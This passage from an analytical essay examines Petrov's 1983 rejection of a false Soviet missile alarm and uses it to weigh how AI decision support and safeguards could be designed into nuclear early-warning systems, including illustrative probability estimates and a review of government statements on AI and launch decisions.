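*How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a commentary from the American research institution Brookings, says it is "anyone's guess" whether an AI would have matched Petrov's judgement. Its concern is that an AI would have learned the doctrine of the time, which it says probably required immediate retaliation against any incoming attack. But it later says that an AI-run centre, or a different officer, would "likely" have taken the five missiles for a strike on the Soviet leadership or made some other mistake.

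"Anyone's guess" is the better-supported answer. According to Podvig, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions, and Russian experts cited by Forden and colleagues said their doctrine required a massive strike. An AI trained on that doctrine might have immediately dismissed a warning of five missiles. The Brookings commentary is also mainly about an AI that could start a war, whereas decision support would only have advised Petrov. It accepts that a very good AI might show more restraint than some people and could act as a check on them.

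In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, rejected a false alarm that had passed every automatic check. This one case shows that an officer can do so, but not how often officers would. Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, and a random guess would have been right half the time.

The outcome also determines which stories people tell. No officer has ever received a warning of a real nuclear attack, so every officer famous for doubting a warning was right. For the same reason, the Cold War's ending without a nuclear attack is weak evidence that its safeguards were good. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that the risk was continuously high and that people managed it successfully, though sometimes barely.

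Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, discusses hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once it has happened. People usually pick out three clues from Petrov's story: the small number of missiles, the single source and the sunlight. Petrov had the first two that night, but the sunlight explanation came from the later investigation. Other evidence pointed towards an attack, including the highest reliability rating, repeated detections, checks that found no fault and a month of extreme tension. If the missiles had been real, historians would now list these as the signs that Petrov ignored.

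Even the evidence available that night is uncertain. Chatham House's case study of the 1983 alarm, a separate work from Messmer's article, says that Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites, that they matched the first warning, and that bad weather prevented a visual check. In Podvig's account, however, operators looked at the picture and saw no launch.

These details could change a program's answer considerably. If the operators could not see the area, their failure to see a missile was not evidence against an attack. In the worked example, removing that evidence raises the chance of a real attack from 1 in 19,000 to about 1 in 4,200. If matching readings from other satellites were also ten times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, the chance would rise to about 1 in 420. With the crisis base rate of one attack a year, the two changes together raise the chance from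 0.5% to 19%.

Matching readings would point more to a software fault than to a narrow reflection, and in that case comparing Oko satellites with one another would have reinforced the error. But the case study relies mainly on published interviews with Petrov, and neither Podvig nor Forden and colleagues mention the check. The claim is a reason to be careful with the satellite comparison, but it is too uncertain to settle what happened.

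Johnson warns against "surgical" counterfactuals, which change one part of the past and assume everything else would stay the same. A modern anomaly detector in 1983 would have needed different computers, more recordings and engineers who knew how to maintain it. The crew would have trained with it, and the rules might have given it a different role. Petrov might not have had the same doubts, because his job was to improve the software that the new program would have replaced.

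Johnson also describes a "minimal rewrite" rule, which favours counterfactuals that change as few established facts as possible. By that standard, a program that compared Oko's classification with its visual picture is a more useful counterfactual than a neural network. Soviet engineers could have built the program, and nearly everything else about the night could have stayed the same.

Small accidents can matter a great deal in such a rare event. According to Chatham House's case study, Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Johnson cautions that counterfactuals can fail for rare events such as nuclear war, because people easily give minor causes too much importance. He values them more for challenging assumptions than for making predictions. The 1983 alarm can likewise help designers think of failures to look for, but it gives them almost no basis for estimating how often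 a new system would fail.

### Design proposals and their costs

Designers can add several safeguards to a warning system, but each one can also lead a crew to dismiss a real attack. The table shows what would happen if crews cancelled an alarm whenever a single check went against it. It uses the earlier illustrative figures, including a 95% detection rate for real attacks. It also assumes that a program that looks for reasons to doubt an alarm would find them for 80% of false alarms and 5% of real attacks.

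| Reason for cancelling the alarm | False alarms stopped | Real attacks missed | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% | None |
| The program reports "cannot classify" | 90% of those with a new cause | 34% | Almost none |
| Operators see no launch in the raw picture | 90% | 24% | Time to look |
| The doubting program objects | 80% | 10% | Almost none |
| Radar detects nothing when it should | Nearly all | 10% | About 5 minutes |

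Most of the harm comes from crews dismissing every alarm that the check marks "cannot classify". If they dismissed only one in ten of the real attacks marked this way, they would miss 8% of real attacks instead of 34%.

A program that can output "cannot classify" doesn't have to force an unfamiliar signal into a known class, though a real attack could get the same label. The crew needs a similar option. Podvig suggests that an entry such as "I don't trust this thing" on the operators' checklist might have helped in June 1980.

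Horowitz and colleagues suggest a related change to the display. Oko's screen showed "launch", which was the program's interpretation. They argue that showing "flash", which is what the sensor had measured, would have reduced automation bias. The officer would then have had to interpret the flash himself. If that took one minute, it would have used a tenth of the ten minutes that Russia Matters says Petrov had. Less experienced officers might also not have known what else could cause a flash.

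Access to the raw sensor data lets a crew notice when a program has misread it. But access alone was not enough in June 1980 or at Serpukhov-15, so officers would also need rules for what to do when the data and the program disagree. People can also miss a faint launch that software would detect, which is why relying on the picture alone does so poorly in the table.

Showing each source separately would make it easier to notice when apparently broad agreement comes from one faulty computer or one biased set of reports. VRYAN's users might have been more sceptical if they had seen how much of its assessment came from reports written to please them. But people may overlook several weak signs that are convincing together. Suppose the odds of an attack start at 1 to 50 and three independent sensors each provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. One sensor alone raises the chance of an attack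 to only 9%, but all three raise it to 71%. A good display would therefore show the combined estimate as well as each source, though reading both takes longer.

A machine limited to raising doubt could attach an objection to an alarm but could not create or cancel alarms. This would develop the Brookings idea of using AI as a check on people, and it would prevent a second program from adding false confidence by agreeing with the first. However, its mistakes would all make missed attacks more likely, and they would matter most in a crisis. With the table's figures of one false alarm a year and one real attack a century, only about 1 in 1,700 of its objections would be to a real attack. At the crisis rate of one attack a year, about 1 in 18 would be. An enemy who learned what triggered its objections could also design an attack to trigger them.

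Testing a program on past false alarms would show whether it could handle causes that have already fooled people. The eight alarms compared earlier are too few for a reliable test. Even if they were a fair sample and the program rejected all eight, it could still fail on up to 31% of similar alarms, at the 95% confidence level. A program that rejects everything would also pass, and adjusting a program until it rejects every past alarm could make it worse at recognising a real attack. The test therefore has to include simulated attacks, especially small ones. Chatham House's case study notes that programmers could include a clue such as the number of missiles, but could not foresee every possible outcome.

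Crews can prepare for software errors by training with staged failures, as Patriot crews now do. But if nine in ten exercises end with a fault, crews may learn to expect one. That would be reasonable in calm times, when the worked example gives an alarm only a 1% chance of being real, but dangerous in a crisis, when the chance is 49%. Exercises also take crews away from duty, and those run on the live system can cause the kind of false alarm they are meant to prevent, as the January 1978 demonstration in the Soviet Far East did.

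Chatham House's case study also recommends including people with different kinds of expertise, since Petrov's engineering background probably helped him question the computer. It acknowledges that more perspectives could slow an urgent decision.

Governments could make all these delays less harmful by giving up launch on warning. Leaders could then wait for better evidence, although an attack might destroy some of their weapons and command posts before they responded. According to Podvig, Soviet planners had already accepted that risk.

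### What governments have said

The main agreement between governments is about launch decisions. According to Brookings, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed late in 2024 that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. Five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts helped lead to the agreement. In 2025, Messmer proposed that all nuclear-armed states join it or at least make similar statements. She also called for talks about how each country sees the role of AI in its nuclear systems.

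As Brookings and Messmer describe it, the agreement does not limit AI in decision support. A program that wrongly reported five missiles to a human officer would comply with it. In an earlier and broader American statement, quoted by Podvig, then secretary of state Antony Blinken said that AI "should not be in the loop" or make decisions about how and when to use a nuclear weapon. Taken literally, keeping AI out of the loop could rule out AI that only advises the people who decide.

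American military planning allows for closer links between AI and nuclear command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Defense Department's 2022 strategy for connecting its forces, known as JADC2. The strategy has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to the second, where it would help organise and analyse incoming information. One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. The strategy is a general plan for decision support and does not establish that AI classifies missile warnings today.
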